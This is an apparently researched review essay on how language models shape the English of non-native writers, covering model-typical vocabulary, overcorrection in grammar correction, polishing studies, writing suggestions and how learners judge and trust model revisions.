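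He also compared news articles from 2020–2021 with those from 2023–2024. In 26 of the 34 languages, that language's 20 most overused words had become more frequent. The average change was a 15.1% increase, while comparison words that models do not overuse became 4.5% less frequent. In Persian, Japanese and Korean, however, the frequency of the overused words fell by more than a fifth. The news collection doesn't record where each sentence came from or who wrote it, so part of the rise may come from articles that models wrote, and part from a change in the mix of websites.

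The lists describe OpenAI's models better than other companies' models. Juzek compared the English word rankings he got with different models, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. GPT-3.5 scored 0.92 against GPT-4.1 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku scored 0.85, and Google's Gemini scored only 0.46. A learner who uses Gemini will therefore see a noticeably different set of characteristic words, and some of what people call AI English is closer to the style of OpenAI's models.

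### Generated essays and student essays

Zhang and Crosthwaite (2025), in *More human than human?*, compared 30 essays by second-language undergraduates at an Australian university with essays GPT-3.5 wrote on the same 30 topics. The students' English was upper-intermediate to advanced. The model repeated word pairs much more than the students did. Its twentieth most common pair occurred 15 times, as often as the students' most common one. Many of the pairs name a topic, such as "nuclear wastewater", but "crucial role" (19 times) and "essay explores" (18 times) could appear in an essay on any topic. "Essential", "contribute" and "addressing" were also typical of the model, while the students' typical words included "different", "possible" and "shows".

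Zhang and Crosthwaite conclude that GPT-3.5 has the more diverse vocabulary. Their counts don't establish this, since a word pair that recurs 19 times in 30 essays is a sign of repetition. Direct measurements, however, do show more diversity in model text. *Lexical diversity, syntactic complexity, and readability* (2025) compares text from GPT-4 Turbo, as it was in December 2024, with 50 essays that students in the United Arab Emirates wrote in class. On one standard measure of vocabulary range, the model scored 118 and the students 67. Both findings can be true because a model can avoid repeating itself within an essay and still use the same phrases in every essay. A learner who reads only one of its essays will see the rich vocabulary but not the repetition.

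The model's essays were also harder to read, scoring at a school grade of 16.6 (university level) on a readability formula, compared with 12.1 for the students' essays. The model's main clauses were shorter, averaging 16 words with everything attached to them, compared with 24 for the students', so long words probably account for most of the difficulty.

Mizumoto, Yasuda and Tamura (2024), in *Identifying ChatGPT-generated texts in EFL students' writing*, also compared ChatGPT's essays with essays by 140 first-year university students in Japan. According to the summary in *Lexical diversity, syntactic complexity, and readability*, ChatGPT's essays had a more varied vocabulary, more complex sentences, fewer errors and more nouns formed from other words, such as "improvement" from "improve". The students used more modal verbs, such as "may", and more expressions of uncertainty.

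A good textbook would differ from learners' essays in many of the same ways, so these studies provide little evidence about whether models are a poor sample of English. Comparisons with native speakers are more useful. In *A Study on Differences between GPT-generated and ENS-written Essays*, Fujiwara (2024) gave GPT-3.5 nearly the same instructions that native speakers had received for 400 essays on part-time jobs and on smoking in restaurants. He generated 100 essays between May 2023 and January 2024 and counted grammatical words, which depend less on the topic than other words do. The table shows his counts converted to rates.

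| Word | GPT-3.5, per 10,000 words | Native speakers, per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| can | 160 | 56 |
| I | 40 | 206 |
| would | 29 | 53 |
| might | 0.6 | 7 |
| if | 0.3 | 61 |

"If" occurs only once across the model's 100 essays, whereas it appears in 295 of the 400 essays by native speakers. A learner who studied only the model's essays would hardly ever see a writer consider a hypothetical. The model's essays also all take the same side on each topic, in favor of part-time jobs and against smoking. Fujiwara observes that the model's prose follows the advice in academic writing textbooks more strictly than native speakers' prose does, so some of its unusual features may be ones a teacher would ask for.

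Hyland (2026), in *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy*, summarizes five studies in which he and Kevin Jiang compared 145 ChatGPT essays with 145 by British undergraduates. He does not name the version of ChatGPT. The ChatGPT essays had fewer hedges (such as "perhaps"), fewer boosters (such as "clearly") and fewer expressions of attitude than the students' essays. They rarely asked the reader a question and almost never included personal asides. ChatGPT relied on phrases built around nouns, such as "the role of", while the students more often used clauses that take a position, such as "it is important to note".

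Hyland concludes that ChatGPT fails to produce effective academic writing. The counts he summarizes show that it argues differently from students, but they don't measure whether the writing persuades readers. *Lexical diversity, syntactic complexity, and readability* describes an earlier comparison by Herbold and colleagues, in which ChatGPT's essays scored higher than those of German secondary-school students. These findings all concern a model's default style, and Crosthwaite's experiment with prompts showed that asking for more hedging can easily produce too much.

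### "Rather than" and the models of 2026

Apart from the version Hyland leaves unnamed, the models in these essay comparisons date from 2024 or earlier. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues tested newer ones in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (October 2026). They studied constructions that say what something is by saying what it is not, and counted them in 4,744 papers on language technology from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. They also gave models the titles and abstracts of real papers and asked them to write the rest. The model figures below are for first drafts based on 2019 papers, with 200 drafts for each GPT model and 45 for each Claude model.

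| Text | "Rather than" per 1,000 words | "X, not Y" per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers, 2019 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Papers from 2026 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.6-sol (2026) | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6-sol (2026) | 1.98 | 1.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | 0.75 | 0.07 |

"Rather than" became about seven times more frequent in researchers' papers. "Not X but Y", which people often cite as a sign of AI, rose only modestly, and "instead of" became less common. GPT-4o used "rather than" no more often than researchers did in 2019, but both newer GPT models used it in every paper they wrote. The habit is therefore recent, and a list of marker words from 2024 would miss it. Zamaraeva and colleagues also cite *AI tells*, an industry study of web articles, which found that GPT-6 Astra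 used a broader group of such constructions roughly 12 times as often as humans did.

This is the best support so far for the poor-sample view, because "rather than" is correct and often useful. Two of the researchers, both highly proficient non-native speakers of English, judged 1,000 examples without knowing which year each came from. Almost none of the 2019 uses annoyed them, but 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoyed one judge and 8.3% annoyed the other. They seldom agreed on which ones. A 2026 paper contains about eight uses on average, so roughly half the papers would contain at least one that annoyed a given judge. The annoying uses tended to disparage the alternative they rejected, which was sometimes one that nobody would defend. Each such sentence is still good English, and a learner who asks about one will be told so.

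Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that preference training causes models' frequent use of "rather than", because raters compare single answers. A single use can make an answer look careful, and raters don't see the phrase repeated across a whole paper. In two public collections of human ratings, answers containing the phrase had 37% and 24% higher odds of being preferred, after adjusting for length. Ratings by other models showed a smaller effect or none. But the researchers also tested Tülu 3, an open model from 2024 whose developers released a version after each stage of training, and found the phrase no more common after preference training than before. If preference training is the cause in commercial models, the effect must depend on the particular ratings those companies use, which outsiders cannot inspect.

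A model that uses one contrasting phrase less often might still draw the same kind of contrast in other words. When the researchers had GPT-6-sol revise its papers in response to a critical review, it used "rather than" slightly less often, but its use of "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77 per 1,000 words.

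## What happens to a non-native writer's text when a model revises it

Most writing requests to ChatGPT are for changes to an existing text, so the imposed-norm view depends mainly on how models revise it. A revision can correct errors, change the register or change the meaning, and a single request may produce all three.

In an essay about smoking, a Chinese university student wrote "I hate them who smoke at the restaurant". Correcting only the errors would give "I hate people who smoke in restaurants". A more formal version might be "I strongly disapprove of people who smoke in restaurants", which is milder but still gives the student's opinion of smokers. GPT-4o's revision, printed in *The Cost of Perfect English* (Liu and Zhu, 2026), also changed the meaning. It dropped the hatred and said that smoking in restaurants exposes non-smokers to secondhand smoke, "universally acknowledged as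 a severe health hazard". The student had argued that smoking harms everyone, but had not claimed that everyone agrees.

Hardly anyone objects to correcting real errors or defends changing a writer's meaning without being asked. The view that models impose a norm mostly concerns register and cases like "hand phone", where people disagree over whether there was an error. Researchers often distinguish light correction from freer rewriting, as *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) does when it tests whether a writer's first language remains detectable.

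### Needless corrections

Overcorrection means changing text that was already grammatical, usually to make it more fluent. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, describe it as a frequent problem when language models correct grammar. Researchers measure it by comparing a model's changes with the corrections that human annotators made to the same sentences:

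precision = model's changes that match the annotators' / all the model's changes

recall = model's changes that match the annotators' / all the annotators' corrections

A model that overcorrects has low precision. The usual overall score, F0.5, gives precision more weight than recall, because this kind of correction is supposed to leave the writer's phrasing alone:

F0.5 = (1.25 × precision × recall) / (0.25 × precision + recall)

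Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, gave seven models 4,384 sentences, mostly by learners. They used a plain instruction to fix all grammatical and spelling errors and return error-free sentences unchanged, and a stricter one to make minimal, precise edits without paraphrasing. The table converts their results for Claude Opus 4.6 into changes per 100 annotator corrections.

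| Instruction | Annotators' corrections it made | Other changes it made |
|---|---|---|
| Fix all errors | 51 | 38 |
| Make minimal edits | 31 | 13 |
| Make minimal edits, with eight examples and a list of 25 error types | 41 | 21 |

Under the plain instruction, the annotators had not made about four in ten of the model's changes. Not all of these changes were needless, since an error often has several good corrections, and some were probably failed attempts to fix real errors. The stricter instruction removed about two-thirds of the unmatched changes, but the model also missed about 20 more of the errors. These effects almost canceled out, with F0.5 scores of 56.2 and 55.8. The other six models' scores rose by 1 to 11 points. A learner who asks for minimal edits will usually keep more of her own wording but miss some real corrections.

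Models can do much better with careful instructions. On a separate test, Karpo and Chernodub raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's precision from 53% with the plain instruction to 82% with a prompt they had refined using another model, matching the precision of the best program trained specially for the task. But they assessed about a hundred candidate prompts for each model they tuned, which no learner would do.

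Gemini also left more sentences untouched when it received many at once, 51% in a batch of 120 compared with 34% when it received them one at a time. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that a model processing many sentences has less attention left for stylistic changes, but they did not test this explanation. If the effect carries over to ordinary use, a learner who pastes in a single sentence will get the most intrusive corrections. However, the sentences in the experiment were unrelated, and the results may differ for a connected essay. Goto and colleagues offer another remedy, having the model correct the same sentence several times and keeping only the edits that recur.

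### Human editors as a comparison

Professional editors and proofreaders also change more than errors. *Style as a Confound* (2026) draws on 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers, which native-speaker editors at one company revised between 2018 and 2025. In a sample of 6,000, the median length changed by only 6.5 words, and the average word grew from 5.20 to 5.25 letters. These measures would miss many changes, since an editor could replace half the words with others of the same length. The editors also followed a 25-page guide, and proofreaders with less supervision may change more. *Comparing human and LLM proofreading in L2 writing* (2025) cites an experiment by Harwood in which 14 proofreaders made between 113 and 472 changes to the same learner essay. Some of them introduced new errors.

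Sung, Csuros and Sung compared how humans and three models, including ChatGPT-4o, proofread the same second-language texts. Both the humans and the models improved how adjacent words fit together, but the models changed vocabulary and sentence structure more extensively and used more varied and sophisticated words.

These extra changes would support the imposed-norm view if they moved learners' writing toward that of native speakers, but *Large language models reshape the language of science* casts some doubt on whether they do. The researchers had ChatGPT and other models polish 1,000 abstracts that Chinese scientists had written in 2020, and the polished versions had denser vocabulary and simpler sentence structure. Abstracts by scientists with English names at American and British institutions changed in the same direction, and the differences between the two groups largely persisted.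 If the models simply made non-native writing more native, the second set should have changed little. The result fits the poor-sample view better, because both groups moved toward a style that neither had been using.

### Four models and 106 essays

Liu and Zhu's study is the most direct test of how polishing affects the way a learner addresses the reader. They had four models polish each of 106 essays on smoking bans and part-time jobs, written by upper-intermediate students in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. They then counted several features per 1,000 words, including hedges and words that address or include the reader ("you", "we", "our"). The table gives their averages, with standard deviations in brackets. The SD/mean columns are calculated from those figures.

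| Version | Reader words | SD/mean | Hedges | SD/mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' originals | 17.16 (22.86) | 1.33 | 7.97 (8.62) | 1.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.92 (5.58) | 2.91 | 7.88 (5.83) | 0.74 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.55 (3.16) | 0.69 | 3.98 (3.75) | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.72 (6.61) | 2.43 | 8.68 (7.09) | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Max | 3.77 (8.10) | 2.15 | 6.50 (6.35) | 0.98 |

All four models removed most of the words that address the reader and used fewer rhetorical questions than the students had. Gemini halved the amount of hedging, GPT-4o left the average almost unchanged and DeepSeek slightly increased it. Polishing therefore doesn't always make a learner sound more certain, although it can in particular sentences. One student from Hong Kong was "for" students taking part-time jobs to cover their expenses, and Qwen changed this to "I strongly advocate".

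Liu and Zhu also argue that the models made the students sound alike. The standard deviation (SD) of reader words, which measures how much the essays differ in their use of these words, fell sharply in every model's versions. Liu and Zhu call this mathematical evidence that models flatten the students' diverse voices into one. But a smaller SD partly follows from a smaller mean. If a model deleted nine-tenths of the reader words from every essay, the SD would also fall by nine-tenths, even though the essays would still differ in the same proportions.

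Dividing the SD by the mean removes this effect. The ratio for reader words is 1.33 in the students' essays, 0.69 in Gemini's versions and 2.91 in GPT-4o's. Relative to the average, Gemini's versions became more alike and GPT-4o's less alike. But GPT-4o's versions have only 1.9 reader words per 1,000, so most short essays probably contain none and a few contain several. This pushes the ratio up, so the higher ratio doesn't show that GPT-4o made the students' writing more individual.

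The hedging figures are better evidence for Liu and Zhu's conclusion. GPT-4o barely changed the average amount of hedging but reduced the standard deviation by about a third, so the students' essays became more alike in this respect. Liu and Zhu suggest that the essays also lost regional differences, but the figures don't show this because the standard deviation is given only for all the essays together, not for each of the three places.

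The instruction Liu and Zhu used is a more serious weakness. They asked the models to polish an essay by a non-native speaker to "the standards of elite American/British academic discourse". Many teachers would tell a student who wanted that style to cut "you" and rhetorical questions. Because the prompt named the norm, the study cannot show that models impose it without being asked. Liu and Zhu acknowledge the problem and recommend tests with neutral prompts, though they defend their own prompt as realistic because students often ask to sound native or professional.

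Telling the models that the writer was non-native may have mattered too. In *Native Design Bias* (2025), Reusens, Borchert and colleagues found that this information strongly influenced models' answers on classification tasks, whether or not it was true. But performance on text-generation tasks varied little between native and non-native users, so the label may have mattered less here than the word "elite".

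Newer models show a similar tendency under milder instructions. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro either to "improve" or just to "rewrite" 300 personal stories from sources such as Reddit and oral histories. Under both instructions, all three models used longer words, fewer contractions and fewer first-person pronouns. When van Nuenen asked them to preserve the author's voice, the changes were 32% smaller on average but went in the same direction. The models became better at avoiding embellishment than at keeping the writer's contractions and "I". The writers were not specifically second-language learners, but the results suggest that Liu and Zhu's prompt exaggerated an existing tendency.

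### Suggestions while the writer is typing

Some tools influence a text as the writer drafts it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied inline suggestions, the gray text that a writer can accept by pressing a key. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans and randomly gave some of each group suggestions from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote in English about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and then wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. English is not the first language of most Indians, but the Indian participants regularly used an English-language work platform, so they are closer to proficient non-native writers than to learners.

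The suggestions supplied 53% of the Indian writers' final text and 42% of the American writers'. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 is the closest match. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a program to tell which country a writer came from. Its accuracy on the emails fell from 82.9% without suggestions to 60% with them. Labeling every writer Indian would have been right for 55% of the emails with suggestions, so the program could barely tell the two groups apart.

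Error repair doesn't seem to explain the convergence. Errors counted by a grammar checker fell by similar amounts in both groups, and the fall among the Indians was small enough to be chance. The content also changed. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. Indians who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with suggestions tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

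The evidence that the Indians' writing became more American is weaker. Both groups accepted text from the same model, which would make their writing more alike whatever the model's style. To check the direction, Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones. Suggestions moved the Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations toward unassisted American writing, and the Americans' writing 0.12 toward unassisted Indian writing. Both effects are small, and the significance tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although only 53 people wrote all the unassisted ones. The common email suggestions also included "finds you well", a stock phrase of office English in many countries, so the emails may have lost Indian features without gaining many American ones.

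### Politeness in emails

*When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* found that models removed 71.5% of pragmatic markers, which serve social purposes such as showing respect. The models removed a far smaller share of cultural markers overall. In the paper's main example, an Indian professional writes "Kindly revert back" and a model changes it to "Please respond". The paper treats the whole change as a loss.

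Suppose a model revises "Kindly revert" by replacing "revert" and deleting "kindly". In Indian business English, "revert" means "reply", but it would puzzle many American readers, so replacing it could help an email to New York. "Kindly" is clear everywhere, and deleting it makes the message curter. A more careful revision would be "Kindly reply", and an email to a colleague in Mumbai might need no revision at all. The right revision depends on who will read the email, which learners may not think to tell the model.

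Studies disagree about whether ChatGPT makes writing more or less polite. Liu and Zhu cite a study by Moon in which ChatGPT replaced students' cautious requests to faculty with blunt ones, while Godwin-Jones cites studies that found ChatGPT too polite and too formal. It isn't clear that learners' requests needed softening. In *Email requests*, which predates ChatGPT, Winans (2020) found that instructors rated second-language students' emails as more polite than native speakers', even though the students made limited use of grammatical softeners such as "I was wondering if".

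Two studies of email writing suggest that models are better at grammar than at fitting an email to its reader. Gao (2025), in *Composing Emails in an AI-dominated mode?*, had students adapt a ChatGPT email to a professor about graduate admission. The emails contained few language errors, but they were long, and the students often left the redundancy in and had trouble adding personal detail. Mohd Adam, Wan Md Adnan and Sulaiman, in *The Impact of ChatGPT and Instructor Feedback on ESL Email Writing*, had 33 Malaysian students revise emails with ChatGPT's feedback and then again with a teacher's. The emails improved moderately after ChatGPT's feedback, mostly in grammar and vocabulary, and improved more after the teacher's. But the teacher's feedback always came second, so some of that improvement may come from the extra round of revision.

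### Asking for a different English

A writer or teacher who asks a model for another variety of English may still get standard English. Lee and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT-4o, using three requests of increasing complexity. When they simply asked for an essay in Korean English, they got standard English. In a spoken role play, ChatGPT responded that it would imitate Chinese English but continued in standard English. Step-by-step instructions helped little, because ChatGPT listed features of Korean English, such as leaving out some sentence subjects, but hardly used them in its essay.

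For the third version, Lee and colleagues supplied outside material, including 25,073 essays by Korean students, five publications on assessing varieties of English, and a million-word corpus of academic conversation among speakers of 51 first languages. ChatGPT's Korean English essay was still just simplified English. In conversation, it started with the hesitations and simple sentences of Finnish speakers, the largest group in the corpus, but gradually drifted back to native-like English. Its feedback on a Korean student's essay improved most. Drawing on the assessment publications, it commented on how well the essay communicated and praised culturally relevant and creative wording, though in fairly general terms.

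Two of the researchers judged these outputs themselves, and they tested only one model, which is now old. The tasks also differ in how much they matter to a non-native writer. A Korean student needs ChatGPT to leave her English unchanged when nothing is wrong with it, not to imitate Korean English. The feedback task comes closest to that need, and it is the one where better instructions worked.

Other evidence on varieties has similar limits. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that when people wrote to ChatGPT in Indian English, its replies kept borrowed words such as the title "Shri" only 14% of the time. But someone who answers a message has no particular reason to copy its vocabulary. Ugwuanyi and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a Nigerian English version of a text and took the unconvincing result as confirmation that the model's training data underrepresents such varieties, but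 one output cannot establish that. They also mention the simpler approach of making the variety a setting. Grammarly offers Indian English but no other variety from outside the inner circle.

### Changes of meaning

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, argue that models change what people say as well as how they say it. All 100 participants in their trial were native English speakers living in the United States, so the trial does not show this for second-language writers. The participants wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o mini. Among those who relied on it heavily, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than among people without it. But although access was random, participants chose how much to use the model, and those with no strong opinion may have been readier to let it write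 for them.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise essays on self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for the cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, told to fix only the grammar, deleted "perhaps" and changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is the opposite of what the student wrote and no longer supports the conclusion. However, the models also received an expert's feedback on each draft. Some of that feedback concerned content, so it may have led them to change more than grammar.

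Such examples show that models can reverse a writer's point, but not how often they do. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) and van Nuenen both found that rewritten texts stayed close in meaning to the originals. In van Nuenen's study, the similarity between original and rewrite averaged between 0.84 and 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts.

Van Nuenen reached the opposite conclusion from Abdulhai and colleagues, though both used versions of MiniLM, a small program that represents a text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Van Nuenen measured how close each rewrite stayed to its original. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models moved the essays further than the students' own revisions did, and all in the same direction. Both sets of measurements could be accurate, but a revision that reverses an essay's argument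 still has the same subject and most of the same words, so a high similarity score is weak evidence that the writer's point survived. To find out how often models reverse a point, people would have to compare the revisions with the originals by reading them.

A model's revision can also change what a learner meant, because the model has to infer the meaning of a faulty sentence before correcting it. *When Scaffolding Breaks* (2025) describes a writing tool in Korean schools, where students produced 632 sentences with a model's help in one semester. The tool generally improved their grammar, but when students mixed Korean with English or left out a subject, it sometimes returned a sentence with a different meaning. For example, a model might change "Yesterday not go because sick" to "I didn't go yesterday because I was sick" when the student meant that her brother was sick.

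## How learners judge the wording a model offers

When a model revises a sentence, the learner has to decide whether to use the new version. She can check its meaning by translating it into her first language, and she can look up a grammar rule. Judging whether the wording sounds natural is much harder, because this takes the experience of English that she lacked when she asked for help.

A model might offer an intern who is learning English two ways to remind her supervisor about a draft: "Please furnish your comments at your earliest convenience" and "Any thoughts on this yet?" Someone who has worked in a British office would probably find the first stiff and the second a little casual, and might write "Have you had a chance to look at my draft?" instead. The intern sees only that both of the model's sentences are grammatical, and she may prefer the first because it contains words she would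 not have thought of.

A learner's choice to accept a suggestion doesn't show how she made it. Fujieda (2026) points out in *Human Judgment in AI-Supported Writing* that a log of accepted suggestions looks the same whether the writer compared each one with what she meant or just liked how it sounded.

### A measure of judgment

Calibration is how closely a learner's trust in a suggestion follows the suggestion's actual quality. Researchers can measure it by giving people a mixture of good and bad suggestions and recording how often they accept each kind:

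calibration = acceptance rate for good suggestions − acceptance rate for bad suggestions

A learner's score is the percentage of good suggestions she accepts minus the percentage of bad ones she accepts. A learner who accepts 90% of the good suggestions and 80% of the bad ones scores 10 percentage points, while perfect judgment would score 100. Accepting everything and rejecting everything both score 0, so a low score does not by itself mean that a learner trusts the model too much. Someone who accepts 30% of the good suggestions and 20% of the bad ones also scores 10 points, but she rejects 70% of the good suggestions.

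The measure requires somebody to decide which suggestions are good. That is easy when a model removes "about" from "discuss about", but a teacher in Seoul and an examiner in London might disagree about replacing "hand phone". The measure also requires an experiment in which people receive suggestions of known quality. Much of the evidence on second-language writers comes from interviews, stated preferences and finished texts, which show where judgment can go wrong but don't yield a score.

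### How non-native writers check a suggestion

*Towards Explainable AI Writing Assistants for Non-native English Speakers* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 15 people who regularly write emails in English, most of them Korean. Two rated their English as basic, seven as intermediate and six as advanced. The interviews took place before ChatGPT came out and covered tools such as Grammarly, Wordtune and QuillBot, some of which offer several rewordings of a sentence without explaining how they differ.

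Six of the 15 learners found it hard to accept a suggestion, mainly because they could not judge its tone. One did not know whether a question in an email to his advisor sounded polite or rude. Another worried that "apply for leave" might make his boss think he was quitting. The phrase is ordinary English for requesting time off, so he risked rejecting a good suggestion.

Participants checked the suggested wording in several ways. Five translated it back into their first language, which can reveal a change of meaning but is a poor test of tone. Korean verb endings mark politeness, for example, so a translation program has to choose a level even where the English leaves it open. Eight looked for sentences by human writers in dictionaries and similar sources, which is probably the soundest method. Two counted Google results, a test that even the nonstandard "discuss about" would pass. One said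 they would search YouTube for "I wish you are doing well" and trust a video partly because of its subscriber count and positive comments. A search for this incorrect wording may not bring up the usual phrase, "I hope you are doing well".

Seven of these writers said they did not fully trust the tools, and seven had given up on getting a result that satisfied them. One doubted the quality of what he wrote with a tool but thought it was still better than writing without one. Three turned to native-speaking friends or a proofreading service for important texts.

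The same four researchers and a fifth then built a tool that supplied the missing information and gave it to 22 non-native speakers who were writing emails (Kim, Le and colleagues, 2024, *How Non-native English Speakers Use, Assess, and Select AI-Generated Paraphrases*). The tool used GPT-3 to offer four paraphrases of any passage the writer selected. For each one, the writer could see a quality score, a translation into her first language and an explanation of its tone and suitable contexts. She could also look up example sentences and how often people use an expression.

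The writers relied heavily on these aids. They typically narrowed down the four paraphrases quickly, then compared the remaining ones carefully, and they often combined parts of several. Some deliberately wrote a broken sentence, such as "I would very thankfull to your kindness", for the tool to turn into English. They reported working more efficiently and feeling more confident in their choices.

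Learners can feel confident in their choices without choosing well. Many of the writers believed that the aids were "better than my judgments", and those with lower proficiency relied on them more. But the quality score favored paraphrases that kept the original meaning while changing the words and structure, and it took no account of whether a phrase was natural or polite. A learner whose sentence was almost right could therefore see a higher score beside a version that changed most of it.

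*Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (2026) found a clearer gap between confidence and competence. Non-native speakers wrote with new English slang, such as "reheat nachos" (roughly, to recycle earlier work), and native speakers rated the results. Having AI rewrite the text made the writers more confident but did not reliably improve the ratings. The writers' confidence matched the ratings better when they had an AI explanation of the slang or an ordinary dictionary of it, and the dictionary increased confidence the most. This may be because explanations help writers judge the wording for themselves instead of just accepting a rewrite.

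Asking another model for a second opinion may not help. In one study, a model rated the same texts higher than native speakers did.

### Do learners simply accept everything?

Some evidence suggests that learners can accept a model's wording without evaluating it. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) cites two studies of students writing in a second language. In a case study, Chinese students revising academic English described mechanically clicking "accept, accept" on everything ChatGPT suggested. In the other study, 35% of 156 Pakistani students reported accepting suggestions for their academic English without critical evaluation. Both findings rely on students' own accounts, and some students may have been reluctant to admit the habit.

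Fluent prose can itself create trust. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a participant who had been writing about social media said the assistant's vocabulary and sentences sounded like those of someone who had researched the topic, and "that's why I kinda started believing in it". Second-language learners may be more susceptible because they often admire the kind of vocabulary that models use, but the study cannot show this because it did not specifically recruit them.

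In a small study, Sakai and colleagues had four Japanese learners write documents and then choose among several corrected versions from ChatGPT, some by GPT-3.5 and some by GPT-4. The learners accepted any GPT-4 correction they could understand. Native-speaking university teachers often preferred simpler versions and complained of unnatural register in the more complex ones.

Accepting only wording one understands is a sensible rule because it protects the writer's meaning, but it does not help with register. A learner can understand "furnish your comments" perfectly and still not know that it is stiff. The rule may also lead learners to reject corrections they need, since the corrections that the Japanese learners found hard to understand often involved their own errors. The study suggests this pattern, but with only four learners it cannot show how common it is. The teachers' preferences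 are also partly a matter of taste, and other readers might have liked the complex versions.

Thewissen (2025), in *AI Meets Academic Writing*, found that revising with ChatGPT did not remove most of the learners' errors, as it would have if they had generally accepted what it gave them. The study, presented at a conference in Louvain, followed 91 Dutch-speaking students in their first year of an English degree at the University of Antwerp. They wrote papers of about 500 words in class without ChatGPT and then revised them at home with its help. The researchers marked the errors in both versions, using a scheme with more than 50 error types.

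The revised papers still contained many errors of every kind, but their vocabulary had become much more varied, and some passages were very unlike learner writing. Variety of vocabulary was not strongly related to accuracy. The students seem to have used ChatGPT mainly to find better words, and less to correct their English.

The students were oddly selective. They adopted impressive vocabulary but passed up corrections that would mostly have been right, which complicates the idea that learners just defer to models. Such a student could score badly on calibration because she accepts too few good suggestions, and a warning against overreliance could make her score worse.

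Other possible explanations are that the students never asked ChatGPT to correct their errors, or that they made new ones while fitting its phrases into their own sentences. Telling the explanations apart would require a record of what ChatGPT suggested and what each student did with it, not just the papers before and after revision.

### A good reason to trust the model

A learner who accepts most of a model's suggestions may simply have noticed that they are usually right. In November 2023, researchers at a large Polish university gave two vocabulary tests to 223 second-language students of English, from upper-intermediate to advanced, and let each student consult only one source. About half used the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and the rest used the online *Longman Dictionary of Contemporary English*, a leading dictionary for learners. The students translated rare English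 nouns into Polish in one test and Polish sentences into English in the other, using verbs with many meanings, mostly as part of phrasal verbs such as "run up against".

| | Dictionary | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns translated correctly | 73% | 87% |
| Verb expressions produced correctly | 53% | 81% |
| Median time per noun | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Median time per verb expression | 52 seconds | 34 seconds |

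The comparison was somewhat unfair to the dictionary. The Longman dictionary is entirely in English, while ChatGPT could translate a whole sentence on request, so a Polish–English dictionary would have been a fairer comparison. The students also used the dictionary on their phones but ChatGPT on desktop computers, and the researchers assigned sources by class, not by student. But a gap of 28 percentage points on the verbs is large, and GPT-3.5 was much weaker than today's models. Choosing the chatbot is reasonable for a learner who needs the right expression now, though the trial did not test what the students remembered afterward.

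The more often a model is right, the less a learner gains from being selective. If a model makes 100 suggestions, 90 good and 10 bad, a learner who accepts 90% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones ends up with 81 good changes and 8 bad ones. Compared with accepting everything, she avoids two bad changes but loses nine good ones, along with the time she spent deciding. She would have done better to accept everything if the two bad changes she avoided were trivial, but not if one of them would have reversed her argument or insulted her supervisor.

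Whether a learner should trust a model depends on what she is asking about. The Polish trial covered questions with definite answers, which the researchers had listed in a key beforehand. Learners also ask many questions about tone or what suits a particular field, and models may answer those less reliably.

### Strong on grammar, uneven on register

Šekrst and Kovačić (2026), in *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, asked six models to find the errors in 20 sentences, correct them and explain the corrections. The sentences were based on mistakes in the homework of biotechnology students learning English for their field. Fifteen contained a total of 39 grammatical errors. The other five were grammatical but used everyday descriptions where a scientist would use a technical term. One called a pigment in tomatoes a "fat-liking colored substance" that protects against "heart and blood vessel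 diseases". A biologist would write "fat-soluble pigment" or "lipophilic pigment", and "cardiovascular diseases".

| Model | Grammatical errors corrected | Technical terms supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38 of 39 | 2 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 of 39 | 5 of 19 |
| GPT-5 | 39 of 39 | 7 of 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38 of 39 | 11 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 of 39 | 15 of 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38 of 39 | 15 of 19 |

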